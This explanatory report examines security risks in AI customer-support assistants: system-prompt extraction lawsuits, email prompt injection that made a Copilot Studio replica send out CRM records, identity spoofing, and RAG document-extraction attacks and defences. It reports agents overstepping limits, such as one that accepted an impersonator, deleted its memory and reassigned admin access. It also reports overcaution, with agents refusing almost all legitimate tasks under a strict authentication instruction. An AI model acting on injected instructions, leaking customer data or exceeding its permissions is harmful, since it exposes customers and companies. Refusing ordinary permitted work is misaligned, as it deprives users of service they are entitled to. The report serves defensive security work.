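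An attacker who can rewrite a system prompt as well as read it can change what the assistant does for everyone who uses it. A flaw at the consulting firm McKinsey made such rewriting possible.

### Whether a system prompt can be a trade secret

A developer who can't reliably stop extraction might turn to trade secret law to stop competitors from using the extracted prompt. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out "through proper means". To win a case, the owner must show that someone acquired, disclosed or used the secret improperly.

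OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot for doctors, made this argument in February 2025 when it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Pathway's chief medical officer registered with the professional identification number of a clinician in Florida, then sent the chatbot dozens of prompt injections disguised as medical questions.

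OpenEvidence said its system prompt took years of investment to develop and that only a handful of employees could see it. It accepted that companies may test a competitor's product by studying its normal answers, as a soda maker might taste a rival's drink. It argued that prompt injection was more like sneaking into the rival's premises to get the recipe.

In its complaint, OpenEvidence described in detail attempts to get the prompt, but alleged only "on information and belief" that Pathway had obtained any of it. Lawyers use this phrase for something a party believes but doesn't know first-hand.

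Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the events consisted of one 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the questions were outside its scope. Pathway argued that it had acquired nothing and that the statute does not cover a failed attempt. It added that OpenEvidence had never identified what was secret about its prompt, even in a sealed filing, and that companies such as Anthropic publish their system prompts.

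Pathway also disputed the account of the registration. It said that its chief medical officer had no US number because he was a licensed Canadian doctor, and that he had used his real name and email address. It added that OpenEvidence's own staff had entered invalid numbers to try out Pathway's product.

The complaint also included claims under computer fraud and copyright law. Pathway replied that the computer fraud statute does not apply to a website open to the public. On copyright, it cited a 2024 report by the US Copyright Office. Pathway read the report as finding that adversarial prompts do not circumvent a technical barrier, because they are technologically indistinguishable from ordinary prompts.

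The court never ruled on these arguments. Doximity, another competitor, bought Pathway. In October 2025, OpenEvidence withdrew the suit without giving up the right to sue again (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in a suit it had filed against Doximity in June.

The trade-secret question was dropped from that case too. The law firm Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* reports that the defendants admitted causing queries about a system prompt to be sent to OpenEvidence's platform. They argued that the prompt was not secret if they had sought it by asking the assistant, as any member of the public could. Instead of contesting the point in court, OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint without the trade-secret and copyright claims and relied on others, including breach of contract.

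In January 2026 the judge allowed both companies' remaining claims to continue, including Doximity's counterclaims for defamation and false advertising. This ruling meant only that the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true. The companies settled in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*). They asked the court to dismiss all claims permanently, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*). The court therefore made no finding on whether anyone broke the law or OpenEvidence's terms of use.

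A third suit concerned copying a product without obtaining its prompt. OpenEvidence accused Veracity Health of asking its chatbot more than 600 tailored questions and using the answers to build an imitation. Steptoe notes that OpenEvidence made no trade-secret claim, possibly because any user could see the answers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that the companies settled in late 2025.

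Lawyers still don't know how courts will treat a prompt that a chatbot can be persuaded to reveal. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Will AI Upend IP?*, single out the unanswered question of what counts as "readily ascertainable" when the source is an AI system. A competitor acquires the prompt only if the assistant reveals it, but if a simple question is enough, the competitor can argue that the prompt was easy to find out. The high leak rates in live applications would support that argument. The owner would then have to persuade the court that prompt injection is not a proper means, which OpenEvidence's cases never settled.

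Steptoe recommends terms of use that explicitly prohibit prompt injection, alongside technical controls. Users may need to actively accept those terms, because Pathway argued that terms a visitor never has to agree to are unenforceable in Massachusetts. Asking visitors to accept its terms before the chat opens would give Marlow a clearer claim against a competitor it can identify, but would do little about an anonymous stranger.

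## Obtaining other customers' records from a support assistant

A stranger who wants somebody else's record from Marlow's support assistant can exploit either of two quite different failures.

Suppose Marlow gave its assistant's order lookup tool access to every order. If a signed-in customer asked about her neighbour's order, the only safeguard would be an instruction in the system prompt, and she could try to persuade the model to ignore it.

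Now suppose she writes to the assistant pretending to be the neighbour, and Marlow's software accepts the claim because her message appears to come from the neighbour's email address. She doesn't need to make the model disobey any instruction, because it is working as Marlow intended when it looks up the customer the software identified and answers her question.

Marlow can fix the first failure by having the software limit each lookup to the signed-in customer's records. This does not fix the second, because the impostor is signed in as the neighbour and would still receive the neighbour's records.

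### An agent with access to the whole CRM

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making AI agents without writing code. The agent read requests from an inbox, checked the client's earlier projects, chose a suitable consultant and forwarded the request with the relevant background, all without human involvement.

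The security company Zenity built a simplified replica and attacked it. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the replica could search a file showing which employee handled which account, retrieve records from a Salesforce CRM and send email. Any message sent to its inbox triggered it, and anyone could write there because the inbox took customer requests.

Zenity Labs' researchers first emailed the agent instructions that made it reply with the names of its knowledge sources and tools, which let them ask for the contents. In the second part of *AgentFlayer*, the agent emailed them the entire account file and then dozens of full CRM records, as many as would fit in one message. The attack was zero-click, meaning no employee had to open or approve anything.

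Zenity classes this as indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrived by email. The attacker didn't need a separate way to exfiltrate data because sending email was one of this agent's functions.

Zenity describes the result as the loss of the company's entire CRM, but it is extrapolating from a small test system. The account file had only about ten rows, though the researchers estimated that the agent could send about 100 at a time. The target was a replica of McKinsey's agent, and the original may have had protections that the replica lacked. Still, *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), an outside commentary from Office 365 IT Pros, calls the report sobering, even though its author admits to being instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports.

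Zenity also searched the internet for real agents that outsiders could reach. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary its researchers released around their talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, reports that they found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents. Nobody knows how many of these could read customer records or would have obeyed the emails.

Microsoft received Zenity's report on 21 February 2025, rated the flaw critical and issued a fix on 24 April. It paid an $8,000 bounty. The emails from the demonstration no longer work. Zenity Labs concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added a prompt injection detector in front of the agent. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, told the conference that an attacker could evade the detector by phrasing the same instructions differently.

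His colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat said that agents often filter their inputs and outputs, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools" (SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025)). A better detector would not close that gap. In the replica, the CRM tool would retrieve any record the model requested, regardless of who had sent the email. Bargury calls filters and instructions "soft" because an attacker can get around them, and he recommends hard boundaries, limits that the software enforces whatever the model does.

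Zenity sells protection for Copilot Studio, and its marketing later described the demonstration agent as misconfigured, with privileged permissions and no check on who was writing to it. Among other measures, Zenity recommends listing the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. That suits an internal tool better than a customer-service inbox, which has to accept messages from strangers. Marlow would do better to let strangers write in but stop the CRM tool from returning records to them.

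After Microsoft's fix, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) recorded another Copilot Studio flaw that could let an attacker view sensitive information without signing in.

In a second test on the same platform, the security firm Tenable (2025) built a travel agent with strict instructions to verify customers' identities before disclosing their details or changing a booking. Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* reports that prompt injection made the agent skip this check and reveal full payment card information. The attacker could bypass the check by overriding the system prompt because the check existed only as an instruction there.

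Researchers built both of these agents themselves, but the cause also appears in production. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* describes a month of authorised attacks on two workplace assistants, one for IT and security and the other for developers. The assistants acted through service accounts with excessive privileges and ignored the permissions of the person asking, a clear case of the confused-deputy problem. The ForcedLeak flaw let CRM data escape through an employee's assistant.

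### How reliably models withhold records

A company that gives its assistant broad access relies on the model to refuse improper requests. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Salesforce researchers, tested whether models do so. It used two test versions of a Salesforce CRM, one with about 29,000 invented records for a company that sells to businesses and the other with about 55,000 for a company that sells to consumers. The models could query the records freely.

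Most of the benchmark tests ordinary office work, but 480 of its 4,280 queries request information the agent should refuse to give. Some are for other customers' contact details or orders, and the rest are for internal figures and confidential company knowledge, such as unpublished pricing strategies. GPT-4o judged whether each answer refused or otherwise showed awareness that the information was confidential.

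With the ordinary system prompt, none of the nine models refused more than 3% of these queries, and several never refused. The researchers then added guidelines telling the agent to decline requests for sensitive information. They also measured how well each model did two legitimate customer-facing tasks, answering questions from the knowledge base and working out which product or other item a customer meant. The results are for single-message requests in the business-to-business CRM, and the last row is a simple mean of the published scores.

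| Model | Refusals, ordinary prompt | Refusals, with confidentiality guidelines | Tasks completed, ordinary prompt | Tasks completed, with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |
| All nine models | 0.4% | 24.8% | 15.5% | 14.7% |

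The guidelines helped, but the average model still failed to refuse three-quarters of the sensitive queries. In longer conversations, the guidelines helped less, with refusals averaging 20%, and reduced task completion more. Average task completion fell from 20.1% to 17.6%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate fell from 26.1% to 15.1%.

Huang and colleagues call this a trade-off between confidentiality and performance. That was true on average, but the effect on performance varied a good deal by model. GPT-4o mini had the largest increase in refusals without losing any single-message performance, while Llama 4 Maverick barely refused more often and did slightly better at its tasks. An operator would have to test its own model to find out how such an instruction affects performance.

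Refusal rates also don't measure how often data leaks. These models often failed at legitimate lookups, so some of the queries they didn't refuse probably produced no useful data. A refusal can also reveal protected data. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) put a protected value into the model's context and then tried to extract it, using nine combinations of model and software. The value appeared in 52 of 895 final answers, and 27 of those were refusals that quoted it. Three of the nine combinations never leaked the value, but the safest course is to keep it out of the context so that no answer can reveal it.

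The models in CRMArena-Pro are now old, and newer ones can respond much more strongly to a confidentiality instruction. *Trilemma* (2026) ran seven open-weight models in a simulation with five agents, changing only one sentence of the system prompt. Agents disclosed personal information in 99 of 140 cases (71%) with no confidentiality sentence, 41 (29%) with a moderate one and 2 (1%) with a strict one. All seven models disclosed less at each step. This result is much better than Salesforce's and suggests that Marlow should at least word its rule strictly. It doesn't show that the rule would stop someone deliberately trying to get around it, and the system-prompt extractions described earlier succeeded despite emphatic secrecy instructions.

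Support assistants can also leak data when no one is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) reports a joint test by the South Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes in which every user had an ordinary request. In one task, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop wanted to know the supplier's name and prices. In another, a customer wanted a refund, and the agent was supposed to act on the customer's internal risk flag without mentioning it. On a set of six tasks, half of them in customer service, one large commercial model handled the data safely in all 60 of the Singapore institute's runs, while the other two models did so in 31 and 33. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, but even the safest one completed the work both correctly and safely in only 35 runs.

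### What changes when a user joins in

A support assistant deals with people who argue, plead and try again, but many tests of leakage have the model work alone. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) compares the two situations, using 14 models and 35 tasks that cover eight kinds of attack, including poisoned documents, fake tools and attempts to obtain restricted CRM data. In one version the agent had no user to talk to, and in the other it talked to a simulated user, played by GPT-4o mini, who could also take some actions in the test system.

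The overall attack success rate was 26.9% without a user and 41.1% with one. For the four CRM tasks, it rose from 5.6% without a user to 24.9% with one. In these tasks, the agent could read a case file that mixed shareable information with protected details, such as a guarantor's passport number. Attackers posed as regulators, claimed to have a supervisor's approval and made legal threats. For the three customer support tasks in which attackers used false identities to seek refunds and email address changes, the rate rose from 4.0% to 16.9%.

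These rises are not purely the effect of a persuasive user, because the version with a user also had longer conversations, with a median of 16 messages against 8, and gave the agent more chances to act. Aleksandrov and colleagues say they cannot separate these influences. They also count a run as a successful attack if the agent breaks any of the task's conditions. One of the three identity tasks involves a legitimate customer who completes verification properly, so some failures in that task could be mistakes in serving the customer rather than breaches.

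GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano account for much of the overall increase. All three did far worse when a user was present, and GPT-5's rate rose from 25.7% to 64.7%. Without them, the average of the published rates rises only from 26.6% to 32.6%. The researchers had set the GPT-5 models to the least reasoning available, which may have contributed. The three Claude models did best, with rates between 8.6% and 16.4% when a user was present. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models in the same family were not always safer.

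The benchmark also shows that one good result should not reassure an operator, because an agent can pass a task once and fail it on another attempt. In an experiment with a smaller group of models, the agents passed the CRM tasks in 88.1% of single attempts, but the estimated chance of passing the same task five times in a row was 74.3%. A stranger using Marlow's website can start as many conversations as the company allows, and needs the assistant to fail in only one of them.

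### When the system accepts a false identity

Restricting the CRM lookup to one customer prevents the model from retrieving anyone else's records, but the software must still identify that customer. On a website, the login usually does this. Identifying the customer is harder over email and telephone, and companies have begun to connect agents to both.

*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes how Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, tested such systems. His findings, which he presented at the DEF CON security conference, earned more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends. Companies evidently accepted many of them as genuine, but the bounties don't show how common the flaws are.

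Several of the flaws arose because different parts of a support system identified the sender of a message differently. When an email arrives, the mail system checks whether the sender is genuine, an agent chooses which account to look up, and a back end retrieves the data. Each may take the sender's identity from a different part of the message, or interpret the same address by different rules. In one case, the mail system correctly verified the attacker's own address, but the agent looked up the victim's account, and the reply containing the victim's data went to the attacker.

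In another case, the attacker gave an email address they controlled, but the mail system and the back end read it differently, and the back end returned the victim's profile. The weakness was this mismatch. As the article points out, neither program was technically wrong, so a company that tested each one separately could easily miss the problem.

Safety training would make little difference here, because the request is ordinary, such as a question about a bill, and everything the model receives indicates that the account holder is asking. The company needs to establish the sender's identity once, convert it to an internal account number and use that number in every later step. If the agent or the back end works out the identity again from the text of the message, the two can end up with different accounts.

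Extra verification can fail for similar reasons. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an agent that required a code sent to the customer's email address before it would change a phone number, and that limited wrong guesses. But the limit was not reliably tied to the account, so an attacker could get more guesses. Some telephone systems trusted the caller's number, which callers can fake, and others asked security questions with answers short enough to guess. De Ceukelaire took over one account that way. A company that protects its chat may therefore still expose the same records by phone.

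Some agents decide for themselves who a user is, so the result depends on the conversation. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers impersonated an agent's owner on Discord. In the channel where the agent already knew the owner, it found that the account's permanent ID didn't match and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the same false identity, deleted its own files, including its memory, and reassigned administrator access. Conventional software that checked the permanent ID on every request would have refused both times.

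If an agent can change account details as well as read them, an impostor may gain control of the account itself, as attackers did in the Instagram takeovers.

### Two customers with the same name

An assistant can also confuse two customers when nobody is lying. Many companies identify callers by name and postcode, and a lookup that returns the first match doesn't show whether a second customer has the same details. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences with tau-bench, a widely used test in which an agent serves customers of a fictional shop.

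No two customers in the original test share a name and zip code. For each of 87 tasks, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person asking for help. They then tested 13 models, with another model playing a truthful customer.

When the lookup returned the other customer first, the agents changed the wrong account in 23% of conversations, for example by cancelling an order, usually without questioning whether they had the right person. They disclosed some of the other customer's data in 93% of conversations. The agents weren't obviously careless, because the lookup had shown them one matching account and nothing to suggest another. These errors disappeared when the lookup returned the right customer first.

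Newer models made the same mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40. This shop's lookup didn't show that more than one record matched. In a separate experiment, where the search result displayed one record but indicated that two matched, the same models always opened the second record and never acted on the wrong assumption.

Zhao and colleagues compared four versions of the lookup, this time with a simulated customer who could give a street address if the agent asked. They ran each version in 1,131 conversations with the two customers in one order and another 1,131 with the order reversed. Where the order is not stated, the figures are averages over both orders or the order made no difference.

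| What the lookup does | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data disclosed | Other customer's street named | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first match, with the other customer first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 28.1% | 11.8% |
| Returns the first match, with the right customer first | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 65.0% |
| Returns both matches | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns both matches, with part of each street address hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
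| Returns nothing until the customer's street matches one account | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.5% |

Returning both matches prevented most of the wrong changes, but it also gave the agent two people's data, and some of the other person's data reached the customer. Hiding the house numbers reduced this leakage, but agents then tended to read out both partly hidden addresses and ask which was right. This told the customer what street the other person lived on.

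The last version avoids the problem by checking on the server. If two accounts match the name and zip code, the software withholds both and tells the agent to ask for a street address. It then compares the customer's answer with the stored addresses and returns an account only if exactly one matches. The zeros result from this design, because the agent never receives the other customer's record. The experiment's main finding is that the check did not hinder ordinary service. Agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name.

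Instructions did not achieve this balance. When the researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol that an ambiguous name and zip code did not authenticate a customer, the models stopped making the wrong changes but also stopped making any of the right ones. Even when only one customer matched, adding that instruction and a note that other customers might also match cut the two models' completed tasks from 67 of 80 to 2 of 80. The models required an email address that the simulated customers didn't have.

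Lookups as misleading as the one in tau-bench seem to be rare. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools from agent software and benchmarks, and found only four that clearly returned just the first of several possible matches. A milder form of the problem was common in agent software, where about 40% of the tools that limited their results didn't indicate that there might be more.

An important limit of the street check, which the researchers acknowledge, is that anyone who knows the street can pass it. It can tell two honest customers apart but can't detect someone posing as a customer. The neighbour in Marlow's case could give the right name, zip code and street without any research. For signed-in customers, Marlow can avoid this problem by having the software take the account number from the login and never letting the model search by name.

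## Copying the document store by asking many questions

A support assistant can reveal its documents a few passages at a time, even if it never reveals another customer's record. A RAG system builds each answer from chunks in its document store, so an attacker with only chat access may collect most of the chunks by asking enough different questions.

Marlow would lose little if someone copied the help articles behind its public assistant, because anyone can already read them. Companies that sell access to their documents have the most to lose. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paid troubleshooting assistant built on a vendor's private support tickets. A competitor who copied the tickets could connect them to a rented model and offer much the same service.

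### Measuring how much has leaked

Researchers describe the target as a store of N chunks. For each question, the search finds the k chunks whose embeddings are most similar to the question's and gives them to the model. The attacker sees only the answer, and doesn't know N or which chunks the search returned. After B questions, the search has returned at most B × k different chunks, and usually fewer because similar questions retrieve some of the same chunks.

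The extraction rate is the number of distinct chunks the attacker has recovered, divided by N. Suppose Marlow's help articles are split into 1,000 chunks, the search returns five per question, and an attacker asks 100 questions. The search returns 500 chunks, of which 300 are distinct. The model's answers reproduce 200 of those, so the extraction rate is 200/1,000, or 20%.

Published studies also use other measures, which can make the same attack look much more or less successful. The last column assumes the same 100 questions had the same results against a store ten times the size.

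| Measure | Calculation | Store of 1,000 chunks | Store of 10,000 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction rate | Distinct chunks recovered ÷ store | 20% | 2% |
| Coverage | Distinct chunks retrieved ÷ store | 30% | 3% |
| Retrieval score | Distinct chunks retrieved ÷ all chunks retrieved | 60% | 60% |
| Combined score | Distinct chunks recovered ÷ all chunks retrieved | 40% | 40% |

A chunk usually counts as recovered if the attacker's copy scores above 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, so a recovered chunk may have large gaps. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) also requires an embedding similarity above 0.85.

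### Random questions and planned ones

To copy a chunk, an attacker has to make the search return it and the model repeat it. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) steered the search with random text from the web. They sent 250 queries to a GPT-3.5 Turbo assistant that searched 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The search returned 452 different emails, and the model produced 208 close copies, about 0.04% of the store. When they targeted personal details instead, another 250 queries produced 205 of them, so extracting a tiny share of the store can still be a serious leak.

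Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tested the idea on live products. In March 2024 they chose 25 custom GPTs in fields such as law, finance and medicine. A simple attack got refusals or no answer, but a revised one made all 25 disclose stored text within two queries, at about 750 words per query. They then put 100 questions to each of two more custom GPTs. They recovered 42% of a 77,000-word novel from one and only 3% of a 1.57-million-word collection of Wikipedia articles from the other. The 3% was still more text, roughly 50,000 words against 32,000.

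Later attacks use earlier answers to choose their next questions. RAG-Thief, by Changyue Jiang and colleagues, uses a language model to generate text that might come before or after a stolen passage, then searches for that text. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) describes an attack that tracks which topics still produce new material, so that it doesn't keep returning to the same part of the store.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, compared six attacks on recent models, allowing each 200 queries. They found that the amount leaked is roughly the product of the attack's two parts:

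leakage ≈ variety of chunks retrieved × share of queries that make the model repeat them

For example, in a test of Zeng and colleagues' random probing against GPT-5.1 and the Enron emails, the two factors were 87.0% and 84.5%. Their product is 73.5%, and the measured leakage was 69.5%. These are percentages of the most that 200 queries could retrieve, not of the whole store.

The second factor depends heavily on the model. On the same emails, the Pirates attack scored 88.3% against Gemini 3 Flash but 6.8% against DeepSeek V3. RAG-Thief scored 64.4% against DeepSeek V3 but 3.3% against GPT-5.1. A company therefore can't conclude from one failed attack that its assistant is safe. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that follow instructions better tend to leak more, so upgrading to a more capable model can increase the risk.

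This may explain why *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) reports that three attacks each succeeded less than 1% of the time against Gemma 2B, a very small model. The paper concludes that these attacks are impractical in realistic deployments. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) also describes existing attacks as having limited practical effect, though it was introducing a stronger one of its own.

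### Recovering the content but not the wording

A request to repeat documents is easy to recognise, so some attackers ask only questions that a genuine user might ask. They collect facts from the answers instead of exact copies of the documents. IKEA, by Yuhao Wang and colleagues, and RAGCrawler, by Yao and colleagues, both work this way.

Yao and colleagues treat the choice of questions as a coverage problem with diminishing returns, since each question tends to add fewer new chunks as the attacker's collection grows. In problems of this kind, an attacker who always picks the question with the largest expected gain is guaranteed to reach, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the chunks that the best possible strategy would reach with the same number of questions. A real attacker doesn't know these gains, so RAGCrawler estimates them from what it has learned so far. Within 1,000 questions,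 it covered 66.8% of the store on average across four document collections and four models.

Coverage counts a chunk once the search has used it for a valid answer, even if the answer contains little of it. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) ran RAGCrawler against five assistants and found coverage between 38% and 84%, but an extraction rate of no more than 1%. That would disappoint an attacker who wanted the documents themselves, but it might satisfy a competitor, because an assistant that Yao and colleagues built from stolen content gave answers with a similarity of up to 0.70 to the original assistant's.

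An attacker can also use many questions to extract a single secret. In a multi-stage inference attack, each question looks harmless, but the answers together reveal something the assistant would refuse to state directly. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) estimates the number of questions needed as H/b, where H is the attacker's initial uncertainty in bits and b is the number of bits each answer reveals. If a supplier's price could be any of 1,024 equally likely amounts, H is 10 bits. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so ten answers could be enough.

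In one of their simulations, an attacker reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy over 20 turns. The company and its assistant were hypothetical, so the figure is weak evidence about real products. The calculation also assumes that the model has access to the secret. If Marlow's search withheld the supplier's contract from the employee asking, b would be zero, and the employee could not extract the contract however many questions they asked.

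### Testing whether a document is in the store

In membership inference, the attacker already has a document and wants to know whether the store contains it. The answer alone can be sensitive. If a clinic's assistant searches patient files, confirming that someone's file is in the store reveals that they were a patient. A publisher might use the same test to check whether a company had copied its books.

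*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for testing whether a document is in the store. Some early methods hid parts of the document and checked whether the assistant could fill the gaps, and others measured how closely its answers resembled the document. A close resemblance doesn't prove that the document is in the store, because the model may have learned about the subject in training or retrieved a different document about it. A more careful test compares the assistant's answers with those of a reference RAG system asked the same questions. This corrects for documents that are easy to guess, but the conclusion is still statistical.

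### Six attacks against four defences

Extraction studies have used such different set-ups that their results are hard to compare. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks under the same conditions. It used three retrievers (MiniLM, GTE-base and BGE-large) and four generators, the models that write the answers (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B). The four document stores held medical conversations, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon facts.

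The table shows the average retrieval score across the four stores, with no defence and with a relevance threshold, which discards chunks that are not similar enough to the question.

| Attack | How it chooses queries | No defence | Relevance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random tokens | Random word fragments | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random embeddings | Text fitted to random points in the embedding space | 56.9% | 28.7% |
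| DGEA | Text fitted to points far from what it has already extracted | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | Learns from stolen passages (a later version of RAG-Thief) | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | Harmless-looking questions | 24.5% | 31.3% |

DGEA's high score depends on the attacker using the same embedding model as the target, which is unlikely, and the score fell sharply when the models differed. IKEA appears to improve under the threshold, but probably only because the measure divides by the number of chunks retrieved. If the threshold discards mostly repeats, the score rises even though the attacker gets no more documents.

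None of these scores measures how much of a store an attacker could copy. The Enron store has 517,000 emails. Even if each of 200 queries returned 20 emails the attacker had not already seen, the attacker would have less than 1% of the store.

The other three defences were a language model that screens queries, an instruction not to reveal private text, and an instruction to summarise the retrieved text instead of repeating it. Screening stopped most of the attacks that openly asked for copies, but not IKEA. Summarising reduced copying in every attack. On a Vietnamese medical store, it cut the word overlap between the answers and the retrieved text from 100% to 4% for the random-token attack. IKEA's overlap there was only 2% before summarising, so it could not fall much further.

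### The cost of copying 1,000 passages

Coşğun and colleagues measured the extraction rate directly. They built five assistants on small open-weight models, gave each a store of 1,000 passages from public datasets, and attacked them with their own method, SNAPRAG. They allowed 2,000 queries against three of the assistants and 1,000 against the other two. They then repeated the attack with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, checking each query and answer.

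| Store | k | Queries to recover half | Extraction rate | Extraction rate with Llama Guard | Queries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical texts | 3 | 997 | 69.7% | 58.0% | 16.7% |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 942 | 68.5% | 50.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed topics | 5 | 453 | 79.3% | 75.3% | 10.8% |
| COVID-19 research | 10 | 219 | 92.1% | 91.8% | 6.7% |
| Scientific papers | 10 | 208 | 96.9% | 96.3% | 1.2% |

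The attack program took about a day to recover half of a document store. The target model's usage would have cost between $7 and $12 at GPT-6 Sol's prices, and between $33 and $60 at those of the more expensive GPT-6 Astra. The attacker would pay this only if the service charged by use. If the chat were free, like Marlow's, the company would pay.

Llama Guard checks for many kinds of harmful content, and only some of its blocks relate to copying. On the Wikipedia store, 17% of its blocks were for intellectual property, which the attack's request for exact copies helped trigger. Half were for hate, probably because the retrieved passages covered subjects such as historical conflicts. Llama Guard might also block a student asking about the same subjects.

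### What defences cost in answer quality

Returning fewer chunks per question slows copying, but it also hurts answers that depend on several passages. How much it slows copying varies. When Zeng and colleagues raised the number of documents retrieved per question from one to four, the number leaked grew much more slowly, because the model tended to repeat only part of what it was given. Qi, Zhang and colleagues found that longer retrieved text consistently led to more copying.

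A relevance threshold works much better against strange queries than sensible ones. In the benchmark by Qi, Sahu and colleagues, the similarity between query and chunk clustered around 0.2 for DGEA and random embeddings, and around 0.4 for IKEA and CopyBreak. A threshold of 0.3 weakened the first two attacks much more than the other two. Raising it to 0.5 or more stopped nearly all the attacks, but the search then missed much of what genuine users needed.

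Summarising the retrieved text removes detail that a user may want and can still leave private data in. Zeng and colleagues found that it roughly halved the leakage from random probing. When the attacker was looking for personal details in the emails, however, leakage increased slightly, because the summaries kept the details the attacker had asked for.

A company can also rewrite the whole store in different words before anyone searches it. Qi, Sahu and colleagues found this more effective than summarising on the two stores where they tried it. They estimate that rewriting the Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days, while rewriting the 1,300 Pokémon entries would cost less than $2 and take about two hours. The attacker would still get the facts, and the company would have to check that the rewriting had not changed a price or a legal term.

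Query monitoring leaves ordinary answers alone unless it raises a false alarm. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-CT*, look at how the search scores are distributed. They expect an ordinary question to match several chunks about equally well, and a question aimed at one person's data to match a single chunk much better than the rest. Their anomaly score is:

A = α(1 − H) + βM

Here H is the entropy of the scores, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and M is the gap between the best and second-best scores. Both are scaled from 0 to 1, and α and β are weights. The system blocks the query if A reaches a set limit. In tests on medical conversations with Llama 2 7B and no defence, 93% of the Pirates queries obtained at least one personal detail. Summarising reduced this to 72%, a rule-based filter to 29% and RAG-CT to 8%.

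Lyu and colleagues don't report how many ordinary questions their method blocks. The number could be high, because a Marlow customer's question about one particular lamp may also match a single help article far better than any other. Monitoring whole conversations also produces false alarms. In a simulation, Balashov and colleagues caught 96% of multi-stage attacks but flagged 5% of harmless conversations.

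### How far the results apply to companies

Store size makes the largest difference. With k set to 5, 1,000 questions can return at most 5,000 chunks. That is five times the size of a 1,000-chunk store, but only 0.5% of a store with a million chunks. The high extraction rates come from small stores, so they are most relevant to a specialist assistant with a few hundred documents. In a large company store, an attacker would do better to look for particular documents.

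Rate limits would also slow copying. Attackers in the tests could send hundreds or thousands of queries. If Marlow allowed each account 50 questions a day, one account would need 20 days to ask 1,000. Someone with 20 accounts could still finish in a day, so the limit helps most where accounts cost money or require proof of identity.

There is little evidence from live products. Coşğun and colleagues attacked only systems they had built themselves, and the main live test is still the 2024 one on custom GPTs. It showed that a commercial product's safeguards could fail. But builders had uploaded the files in that test to assistants the public could use, whereas a company's internal store is normally behind a login.

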